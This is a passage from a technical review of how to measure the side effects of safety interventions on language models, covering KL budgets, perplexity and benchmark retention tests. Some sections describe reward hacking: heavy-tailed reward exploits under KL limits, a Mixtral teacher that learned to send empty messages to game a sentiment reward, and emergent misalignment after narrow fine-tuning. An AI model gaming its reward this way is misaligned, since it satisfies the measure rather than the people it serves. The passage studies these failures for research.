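Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution exists whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold *t* and raises the probability of exceeding it to *c*/*t*, where *c* is the desired increase in the mean. Since each such value is at least *t*, together they add about *c* or more to the mean. The cost is approximately

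$$D \approx \frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

Suppose the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, with a 1/*t*³ chance of a reward above *t*, and *c* is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new distribution exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.0024 nats. Raising the threshold further brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the mean reward stays at least 10 higher than before.

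If the chance is *e*<sup>−t</sup> instead, which is light-tailed, the same construction requires a KL of about 10 nats at either threshold, because extreme values are much rarer to begin with. Theorem 2 shows that under any construction, a limit on the KL also limits the mean of a light-tailed quantity, and the mean returns to its original value as the KL goes to zero.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which choose one token at a time. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text. One can then multiply the probability of every response by a factor that depends only on its reward, and work out the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. So if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, some model with almost no KL divergence from the reference model has an arbitrarily high average reward.

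Now suppose that the true value *V* is light-tailed and the errors make the total reward heavy-tailed. A model with almost no divergence then has almost the same true value as the reference model (Theorem 2), but its measured reward can still be enormous (Theorem 3). Training has achieved nothing useful, and this can't be detected from the reward or the KL. This alone doesn't prove damage, since the true value barely changes. But if the harm from a single response is heavy-tailed, the same arithmetic shows that a tiny divergence can make the average harm very large.

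Theorem 4 gives conditions under which RLHF works. If the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty far enough raises the average true value to any chosen level. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the true value and the error are probably not independent in practice. For example, responses with large errors may also be ones that people dislike.

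The first three theorems show that bad models exist within a small divergence, but not that training will find them. The researchers think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once the divergence can't grow, a model can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may reduce its divergence elsewhere by giving up quality there. The researchers base this argument on a simple model of the trade-off and give no experimental evidence for it.

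"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored tens of thousands of texts made of random tokens or written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The Llama model was so unlikely to write that sequence that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

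Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two reward models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. For the same reason, heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and true value. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, provided very large true values don't matter for the task.

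Another remedy is to limit the Rényi divergence instead of KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of reward distributions that includes some with heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio *p*/*p*<sub>ref</sub>, whereas KL is the average of the logarithms, so a few huge ratios affect the Rényi divergence much more. In the earlier example, where a behaviour went from one in a million to one in a thousand, the Rényi divergence is 0.69 nats and KL is 0.006. The Rényi divergence would also be harder to estimate from samples, because it depends heavily on responses that a sample may not include.

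### Closeness to an imitator

Everything so far takes the reference model as a safe starting point. A base model has learned to imitate the people who wrote its training text, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a model close to the base model won't necessarily behave like those people, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality as ordinary distances do.

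Suppose a person never takes some harmful action, and an imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The KL of the person from the imitator is about 0.001 nats. Training on human text reduces the KL in this direction. If the changed model is identical to the imitator, the KL between them is zero, but the KL of the changed model from the person is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an action that the person never takes. A KL budget limits how much training can amplify such mistakes, but only relative to the imitator, which already makes them.

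Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computer program that might describe how the person acts, weighted towards shorter programs, and updates towards those that best predict the person's actions. One program might be "act as this person always has", and another "act as this person always has until a certain new event happens, then do whatever maximises the reward". Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so past data can't distinguish them. The second has less weight only because it is longer.

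If the extra instructions take *n* bits, the second program has about 2<sup>−n</sup> times the weight of the first. A model that adopts the second program's plan after the event diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.69*n* nats in total (about 14 nats for 20 bits), however many actions it then takes. More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the researchers prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

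A program that searches for the best plan would need far more than 20 bits. At 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, well above the budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used. But those budgets apply to one short response, while the bound covers everything the model does over its lifetime. A model allowed 10 nats per response could pass 693 nats in 70 responses. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run, so it shows what could go wrong with very careful imitation, not that present language models behave this way.

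Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and they trained another to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried a fixed KL penalty, but it either prevented the teacher from learning or became too small to matter once the teacher found a high reward. They therefore built a network whose KL divergence could not exceed a set limit in each 256-token conversation, and ran it with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

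With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model gave a neutral score of 0.5, and this was better than risking a negative score. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns, while it established the pattern. After that, the base model also predicted empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy but could not always keep it up.

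Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats makes a pattern at most 22,000 times more likely. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the trained model had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the teachers' behaviour, it chose the base model over the 10-nat version in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat version in 88.7%.

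When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty responses were about as frequent as in shorter conversations under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget, even though the average divergence per token was lower. This supports setting budgets for whole conversations. Silence happened to be a simple strategy, but the researchers did not show that high-reward strategies are simple in general, so that step of the theory remains untested.

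Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Under a limit of 0.1, a model can give 10% probability to an action that the base model never takes, whereas any finite limit on reverse KL rules that action out. They also show that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the flawed reward, even when the base model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

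The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three descriptions give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help.

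As long as the true description is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any model's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the person, so a model that stays within the KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the person. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for dropping descriptions is low enough. In theory, requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also note that keeping a model close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass human ability.

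### A large divergence without harm

A strict KL limit can also block changes that do no damage. One test of this comes from research on emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a company to prevent this when it lets customers fine-tune its models. One is to add a KL term with a weight of 0.1 to the loss, which keeps the model close to its original version on the customer's data.

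The KL term worked well as a defence. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on subtly harmful medical advice, another language model judged 19.75% of its answers to general questions to be misaligned. With the KL term, the figure was 1.58%. For code, legal advice and security advice, the reductions were also about 90% or slightly more, and the model wrote fewer incoherent answers. But the term limited how much the model learned from the customer's data, as well as how far the misalignment spread to other topics. On held-out medical questions, for example, the share of bad answers fell from 51.73% to 35.77%, though a company would welcome that reduction.

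The researchers then tried harmless lessons. They wrote algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division exchange meanings. They also used questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and ordinary mathematics problems. The first two experiments used supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the last used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter one. Accuracy, in percent, was:

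| Task | Before training | Without KL term | With KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra, swapped symbols (three versions) | 0–1 | 30–38 | 0–1 |
| Faroese questions | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

With the KL term, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols. To learn them, it has to give high probability to answers it had previously given very low probability, and any KL penalty penalizes that change heavily. Yet it learned Faroese slightly better with the term than without, and repeated runs confirmed the improvement. So learning a new task does not necessarily require a divergence so large that the penalty prevents it. The small loss in mathematics was measured on only 100 questions, averaged over three runs, so it may be partly noise.

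These results show that a KL term can block a harmless lesson, but not whether learning the swapped symbols would have damaged the model's other abilities. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 1B learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. Its forward KL on the puzzles reached 70.6, yet its average score on the other tasks rose by 0.6 points. A KL limit based on most of the figures in this field would have ruled out that model.

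Kaczér and colleagues found a defence that still let the model learn the swapped symbols. They mixed harmless examples, excluding refusals, into the training data, choosing ones that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do. Adding 5% of such examples reduced emergent misalignment by about 94% on average. However, roughly 11% to 15% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 0.5% to 2.3% with the KL term.

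In RLHF, whether a large divergence is dangerous also depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes reward models trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Training with an ordinary reward model worked much better with a KL penalty. With a pessimistic reward model, the penalty was unnecessary because moving away from the reference model no longer led to responses with inflated scores.

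## Held-out perplexity

KL divergence compares two models' probabilities, whereas perplexity scores one model on a text. The text must be new to the model, since a model can predict memorised text well without being good at anything else. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the average loss per token. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, define perplexity equivalently as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

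The change in a model's average loss, in nats per token, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new perplexity to its old one. For example, *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering raised a small Llama model's perplexity on English web text from 24.29 to 24.77. Since ln(24.77/24.29) is about 0.02, the steered model typically gave each token about 2% less probability. The same rise of 0.48 from a starting perplexity of 6 would be 0.08 nats, so developers should state the limit on a perplexity increase as a ratio or in nats.

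### The relation to KL divergence

Suppose the reference model wrote the text. The expected rise in loss per token is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ln p(x)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p)$$

This is the forward KL per token, so on average it can't be negative.

Now suppose that people wrote the text, and write *h* for the distribution of what they write. A model's expected loss is the entropy of *h*, which is the part that no model could predict, plus the KL divergence of *h* from the model. The entropy is the same for both models and cancels, which leaves

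$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{KL}(h \,\|\, p) - \text{KL}(h \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

This difference is negative whenever the changed model predicts human text better than the reference model did. In the earlier yes-or-no question, the reference model says "Yes" 90% of the time and the changed model 50%. If people say "Yes" 70% of the time, the two terms are 0.08 nats for the changed model and 0.15 nats for the reference model, so the loss falls by 0.07 nats, although the forward KL between the models is 0.37 nats.

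The same formula applies to text from any third source. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports perplexity on the answers in Alpaca, a collection of instructions with responses. Safety fine-tuning lowered the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 7.10 to 6.59 (−0.07 nats), while training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses raised it from 7.10 to 8.42 (+0.17 nats). The decrease may mean only that fine-tuning moved the model's style closer to Alpaca's.

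Two models can also predict a text equally well while assigning different probabilities to the next token. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta trained separately from scratch. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text are 5.68 and 5.47, a difference of 0.038 nats in log perplexity, but the KL divergence between the models is 0.197.

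### What the average hides

A rise of 0.02 nats per token in average loss could come from a rise of 0.02 nats on every token, which no user would notice. It could also come from the model losing specific facts. If one token in 230 is a name or a number that the model used to predict with near certainty, and its probability drops to 1%, the average rises by the same 0.02 nats even if no other token changes.

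In a study of how well models use information from much earlier in a long document, Fang and colleagues found that this kind of dilution matters in practice. To find the tokens that depend on such information, they compared each token's log-probability given all the preceding text with its log-probability given only a short stretch before it. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became much easier to predict with the full text. Across several models, ordinary perplexity on these reports did not correlate with scores on a long-document benchmark, while perplexity on only the tokens that depended on distant text had a correlation of −0.96 with those scores.

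*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can fail to reveal errors in a wide class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose a model can confidently copy a certain string of zeros and ones at any length. If one bit is flipped in a long enough piece of that string, the input changes so little that the model's predictions barely move, and it writes out the original string instead of the altered one. The copy is wrong at only one position. If the model gave the correct bit there a probability of 1%, the error adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, which raises the average over 1,000 bits by less than 0.005 nats. As the string grows, the average loss on the failed copy approaches the loss on a successful one.

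Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Suppose, as Veličković and colleagues do, that a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. At 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, its average loss is 0.50 nats. At 99% confidence and 85% accuracy, the loss is 0.70, so the more accurate model has the worse perplexity. They saw a similar reversal when they trained a small model to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On new strings as short as those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate saved version of the model had one of the worst perplexities. An intervention that changes a model's confidence could therefore raise or lower perplexity without a matching change in ability.

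Perplexity can also hide changes in a model, because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The quantised models' log-probabilities looked like the original ones with roughly symmetric noise added. As such noise grows, perplexity stays the same but the text the model writes gets steadily worse. The paper recommends reporting KL divergence as well. On text sampled from the original model, the changes can't cancel on average, because the expected rise in loss is a KL divergence.

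Perplexity may even improve while a model's internals deteriorate. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), storing Gemma 2 2B's weights in 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.65% but degraded 18.7% of the active features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers can often interpret. It isn't clear how much ability the model lost as these features degraded.

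In a study of compressed and randomly damaged models, *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) found that among facts the intact model knew, those with rare answers tended to disappear first. Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, and rare answers take up few tokens in ordinary text, so losing these facts adds little to perplexity and is easy to miss. Safety training may not damage models in the same order, but a developer can't assume that it spares rare facts.

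### Web text and chat models

Training a model to chat usually raises its perplexity on web text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF models with their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting the text.

Much of this rise may be harmless. A web page can continue with an advertisement, a menu or an angry comment, and a base model spreads its probability over all of them. A chat model has learned to write helpful answers, so it gives these continuations less probability, which doesn't make it less useful to its users. The RLHF models were worse than base models even at predicting other people's conversations with assistants, but better at predicting their own text. When they generated text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly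 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Their probability had become concentrated on particular phrasings, so equally good answers in different words became less probable.

However, the change is more than superficial. Li and colleagues trained both base and RLHF models further on text from the same collections, and the RLHF models still predicted it worse. Their ability to predict varied text was therefore not easy to restore, although this doesn't show that they had lost knowledge. The reference model for a later safety intervention should thus be the chat model, not the base model.

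### The choice of text

An intervention can pass or fail depending on the text on which a developer measures perplexity. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method for making models less toxic by dampening the neurons that respond most to toxic text. For MPT-7B, an open model, the method raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.0 to 6.3 (0.05 nats) and on a collection of toxic comments from 197 to 398 (0.70 nats). The second rise is intended, so a developer who included toxic comments in the held-out text would count the method's success as damage. But testing only on Wikipedia would not reveal whether the model can still, for example, discuss racism with a historian.

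Perplexity figures can mislead, even on the right text, if the procedure changes. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a program has to split long documents. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model has little context for them. A sliding window reduces this problem by making successive pieces overlap. In the quantisation study of Gemma 2 2B, perplexity was 459 with separate pieces and 46 with a sliding window. Storing the weights in 6 bits raised the first figure by 4% and lowered the second by 3%, so the choice of procedure determined whether the model appeared to have got worse.

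Some papers instead use another model to measure the perplexity of text that the changed model wrote. This perplexity can be low even when the text is bad. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score the output of altered models, and the results did not match judgements of coherence. The paper's explanation is that if a model writes the same word 20 times, the scoring model gives that word a high probability of appearing again, so the perplexity is low.

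### Three studies of steering

Three studies from 2025 used perplexity to measure the side effects of steering, with different texts and different results.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of building steering vectors by using them to steer Gemma 2 2B towards nine targets, such as anger, praise and talk of weddings. It measures perplexity on 100 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For three of the methods, perplexity stayed close to its starting value up to a steering strength of about 40. For the fourth, it changed at a lower strength. Above a strength of about 40, perplexity rose for all four.

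They also ran MMLU and a harder version of it, MMLU-Pro, at strengths from 0 to 200. Scores stayed near their starting values below 50, then fell sharply between 50 and 150. In this experiment, perplexity and the benchmarks indicated similar damage at roughly the same strength. The evidence is coarse, since the researchers used only five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and tested vectors for only three of the nine targets. Staying below the threshold can also make steering less effective, since their vector for making the model talk about love worked best at a strength of 80.

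Two later studies found a similar pattern, although they measure intervention strength on different scales. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), which reduces toxic output, perplexity stayed low in many layers up to a strength of about 0.4, then rose steeply, especially in early and middle layers. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity got clearly worse only at strengths of 0.8 and above.

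The threshold may partly reflect how perplexity works. Forward KL is zero at zero steering strength and can't be negative, so for small strengths it grows with the square of the strength. If forward KL is 0.01 nats per token at a strength of 10, it would be 0.16 at 40 and 0.64 at 80. Taking the exponential gives perplexity rises of 1%, 17% and 90%, which on a graph look like a flat stretch followed by a sudden climb. The formula for human text differs, but a similar curve is likely if the reference model predicts that text well. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that steering has no side effects at those strengths.

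Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, concluded that steering harms performance. They steered Llama 3 8B towards personality traits, political leanings and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. Because web text doesn't suit a chat model, they had the unsteered model answer questions and measured how well the steered model predicted those answers. Perplexity got worse on almost all topics, even at a steering strength of 1.

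The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Hao and colleagues note that their method approximates the KL divergence between the two models. Almost any change to a model, good or bad, should raise the measured value, so only the size of the rise is informative. In the same paper, the model's MMLU score at a strength of 2 was 3.7% above its starting value when the researchers built each vector from 89 examples.

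Valentino and colleagues, whose Llama figures appeared at the start of this section, wanted models to judge arguments by their logic rather than by how believable they sound. They measured perplexity on 2,000 web texts in each of English, Chinese and German, and tested reasoning on two tasks they had not built the vectors for. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when formal logic and common sense conflict.

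| Model | English perplexity | Rise (nats per token) | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.29 → 24.77 | 0.02 | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.59 → 15.17 | 0.04 | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.95 → 20.58 | 0.08 | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |

The researchers describe the effects on perplexity as minimal. Yet Gemma lost 10 points on ProntoQA, or 16.1% of its original score. It also had the largest rise in perplexity, so perplexity could be used to identify the most damaged model, but the size of the rise gave little indication of how severe the damage was. Qwen's perplexity rose about half as much as Gemma's in nats, and its reasoning scores did not fall. Under a limit of a 10% rise, Gemma would have passed on the English and German texts, where perplexity rose by just under 9%, and failed on the Chinese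 ones, where it rose by 12%.

### What a perplexity budget can do

Calculating perplexity requires only one probability per token, whereas calculating an exact KL divergence requires the whole distribution at every position. According to a README in Debian's source archive for a tool that calculates both, storing the reference model's scores for one standard test text takes 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3.

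Perplexity is also continuous, so it can reveal a small change in a model before any test answer changes. Scoring both models on the same text makes the comparison precise. In sample output from a tool that does this, published on the documentation site Mintlify, a model's perplexity was 6.23 before quantisation and 6.41 after, each with an uncertainty of about 0.04. The uncertainty in the difference was only 0.005, because a passage that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Despite the small change in perplexity, the two models' most likely next token differed at 8% of positions.

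Perplexity needs no labelled answers, so developers can calculate it for any subject or language with enough text. After removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, they could measure it separately on introductory virology, general biology and French novels, and look at the tokens with the largest losses as well as the average loss. A large rise in perplexity on text that the model should still handle is a good reason to investigate.

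A small rise in perplexity doesn't prove that the model kept its abilities, even on the subject of the text. The test only measures how well the model predicts existing text, without having it write anything. A model that has started to refuse harmless questions about influenza may still predict an influenza textbook as well as before.

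## Benchmark retention

Unlike a perplexity test, a benchmark has the model answer questions, which a program scores. Benchmark retention compares the scores before and after an intervention. A model that goes from 60% to 57% has retained 95% of its score and lost 3 points. On multiple-choice tests, the ratio can understate the loss, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. With four options per question, a model that falls from 65% to 45% retains 69% of its score but has lost half of its lead over guessing. Most studies report the loss in points, which is also easier to analyze statistically.

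Showing that a capability loss is small is much harder than spotting a big one, like those of the early InstructGPT models.

### What "no significant drop" leaves open

Papers often conclude that a model kept its abilities because its score did not drop significantly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a good version of the test behind such claims. It uses only the questions where the model's answer changed from right to wrong (*b* of them) or from wrong to right (*c* of them). If the intervention did no net harm, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the test computes the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

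If a model loses nine answers on a 100-question test and gains three, its score falls by 6 points, but the developer can truthfully report no significant drop. If losses and gains were equally likely, nine or more of the twelve changed answers would be losses about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A shorter test would make a non-significant result even more likely. With enough questions, even very small drops can be significant. Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops of as little as 0.3% to real degradation, a loss that many developers would readily accept.

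The test is a reasonable way to detect damage, but showing that a model is within a budget requires evidence that the damage is below some limit. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that compressing a model had left its quality essentially unchanged. None included a threshold, stated in advance, for how large a difference would count as a change.

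### Non-inferiority tests

In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets the largest acceptable loss, the margin *ε*, before seeing any results. The changed model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its loss lies below *ε*. A short test makes passing harder because it gives a wide interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses this rule and notes that regulators of medical trials also require the margin to be fixed beforehand.

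The interval should be a paired one, which takes account of both versions answering the same *n* questions. Score each question 1 if the answer was lost, −1 if it was gained and 0 otherwise. The average score is the loss *δ* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the usual formula for the error of an average gives

$$\delta \;\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

On a test of 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU, a changed model might get 3% of the questions (420) wrong that the original got right, and 2.5% (350) right that the original got wrong. The net loss is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The model passes a test that allows a loss of up to 1 point, because the whole interval is below that margin, but it would fail a test for "no significant drop", because the interval excludes zero. By choosing the 1-point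 margin, the developer has decided that this loss is acceptable, even though it is real.

If the model scores around 70%, treating the two runs as independent would widen the interval to between a gain of 0.6 points and a loss of 1.6, and the same model would fail.

If the model loses three answers and gains two in a subject with 100 questions, the interval runs from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 5.4, so the developer can rule out only larger losses. The formula is also rough with only five changed answers. Even if the model loses no answers on these questions, the developer can't rule out a small loss across the subject, because a model that loses 3% of its answers in the subject would still show no losses on 100 questions about 5% of the time. A margin of 1 point on the whole of MMLU therefore doesn't guarantee the same margin for any of its 57 subjects.

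Singh gives a formula for planning the length of a test. If *p* is the share of questions on which the two versions differ in correctness, the number needed is

$$n = p \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

The first number limits the chance of wrongly passing a model to 5%, which is slightly laxer than the 95% interval above. The second gives a model with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. If answers change at the rate typical of compressed models, a test on MMLU needs 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1. A model with a true loss smaller than the margin needs more questions, because *ε* becomes the margin minus the true loss. In the worked example, where 5.5% of answers changed, a margin of 1 point would require about 3,400 questions for a model with no true loss and about 13,600 for one with a true loss of half a point.

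The margin should depend on how much a loss would harm users, but it often depends on the smallest difference the test can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* chose 2 points because its 2,000 questions could not detect a smaller difference. That is an honest reason, but a developer who can tolerate a loss of only 1 point needs a test with more questions. Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse, because anyone can then pick a margin that the results meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on activations, added a 7-point margin after the outcomes were known, and properly labels the analysis exploratory.

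*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a test of whether a model's accuracy stayed within a margin fixed in advance after preference training that was not safety training. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings, in eight runs with different random seeds. Each of three tasks had 160 questions and a margin of 5 points in either direction. Extracting facts passed, with a fall in accuracy of 0.55 points. Writing instructions for software tools fell by 3.52 points and failed, because one of the two intervals that Yuan required extended past 5 points. Sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points and also failed. The plan required all three tasks to pass. This rule needs no correction for multiple testing, because each added task makes an overall pass harder.

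Yuan's results also depended on how answers were scored. Partway through training, accuracy on extraction appeared to drop to 61.6% because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. Counting such pairs as equal raised accuracy to 98.8%.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurement of a large loss. They retrained all the weights of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, in five passes through 1,000 safety examples. Other developers had made all three models from the same Qwen chat model.

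They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the model's reasoning is always one short sentence saying that it should not answer, followed by a refusal. The examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about why a request is harmful. To measure harmfulness, the researchers asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. To measure reasoning, they used competition problems (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were:

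| Version | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered scores by 7.1 points on average and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

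For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without reducing its harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The GPQA scores here are based on 198 questions, so they are quite uncertain. The 23-point loss that DirectRefusal caused in s1.1-32B is too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Even if the two versions of the model disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow, the confidence interval would run from about 10 to 36 points. SafeChain caused a net loss of 14 correct answers on the same test. If the model lost 24 and gained 10, the interval excludes zero, but if it lost 40 and gained 26, the interval includes zero. The published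 totals don't show how many it lost and gained. The DeepSeek model's 1-point loss amounts to two questions. On AIME, which has 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they acknowledge that they tested only supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little capability because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model. Three papers in 2026 developed that idea.

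### Safety data closer to the model's own output

Xie and colleagues, who had the model rephrase the DirectRefusal examples before training it on them, got similar results at a larger scale. With s1.1-32B, ordinary training lowered average reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while training on rephrased examples lowered it to 60.1%. For the smaller model, they fixed the number of examples at 600 and raised the rephrased share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But with STAR-1, a dataset whose examples contain fuller reasoning, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 points.

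In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write its training examples from scratch. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, had the model answer harmless prompts normally, and kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model on those responses without the added instruction. For Qwen3-4B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Across seven models, reasoning accuracy fell by at most about 1 point.

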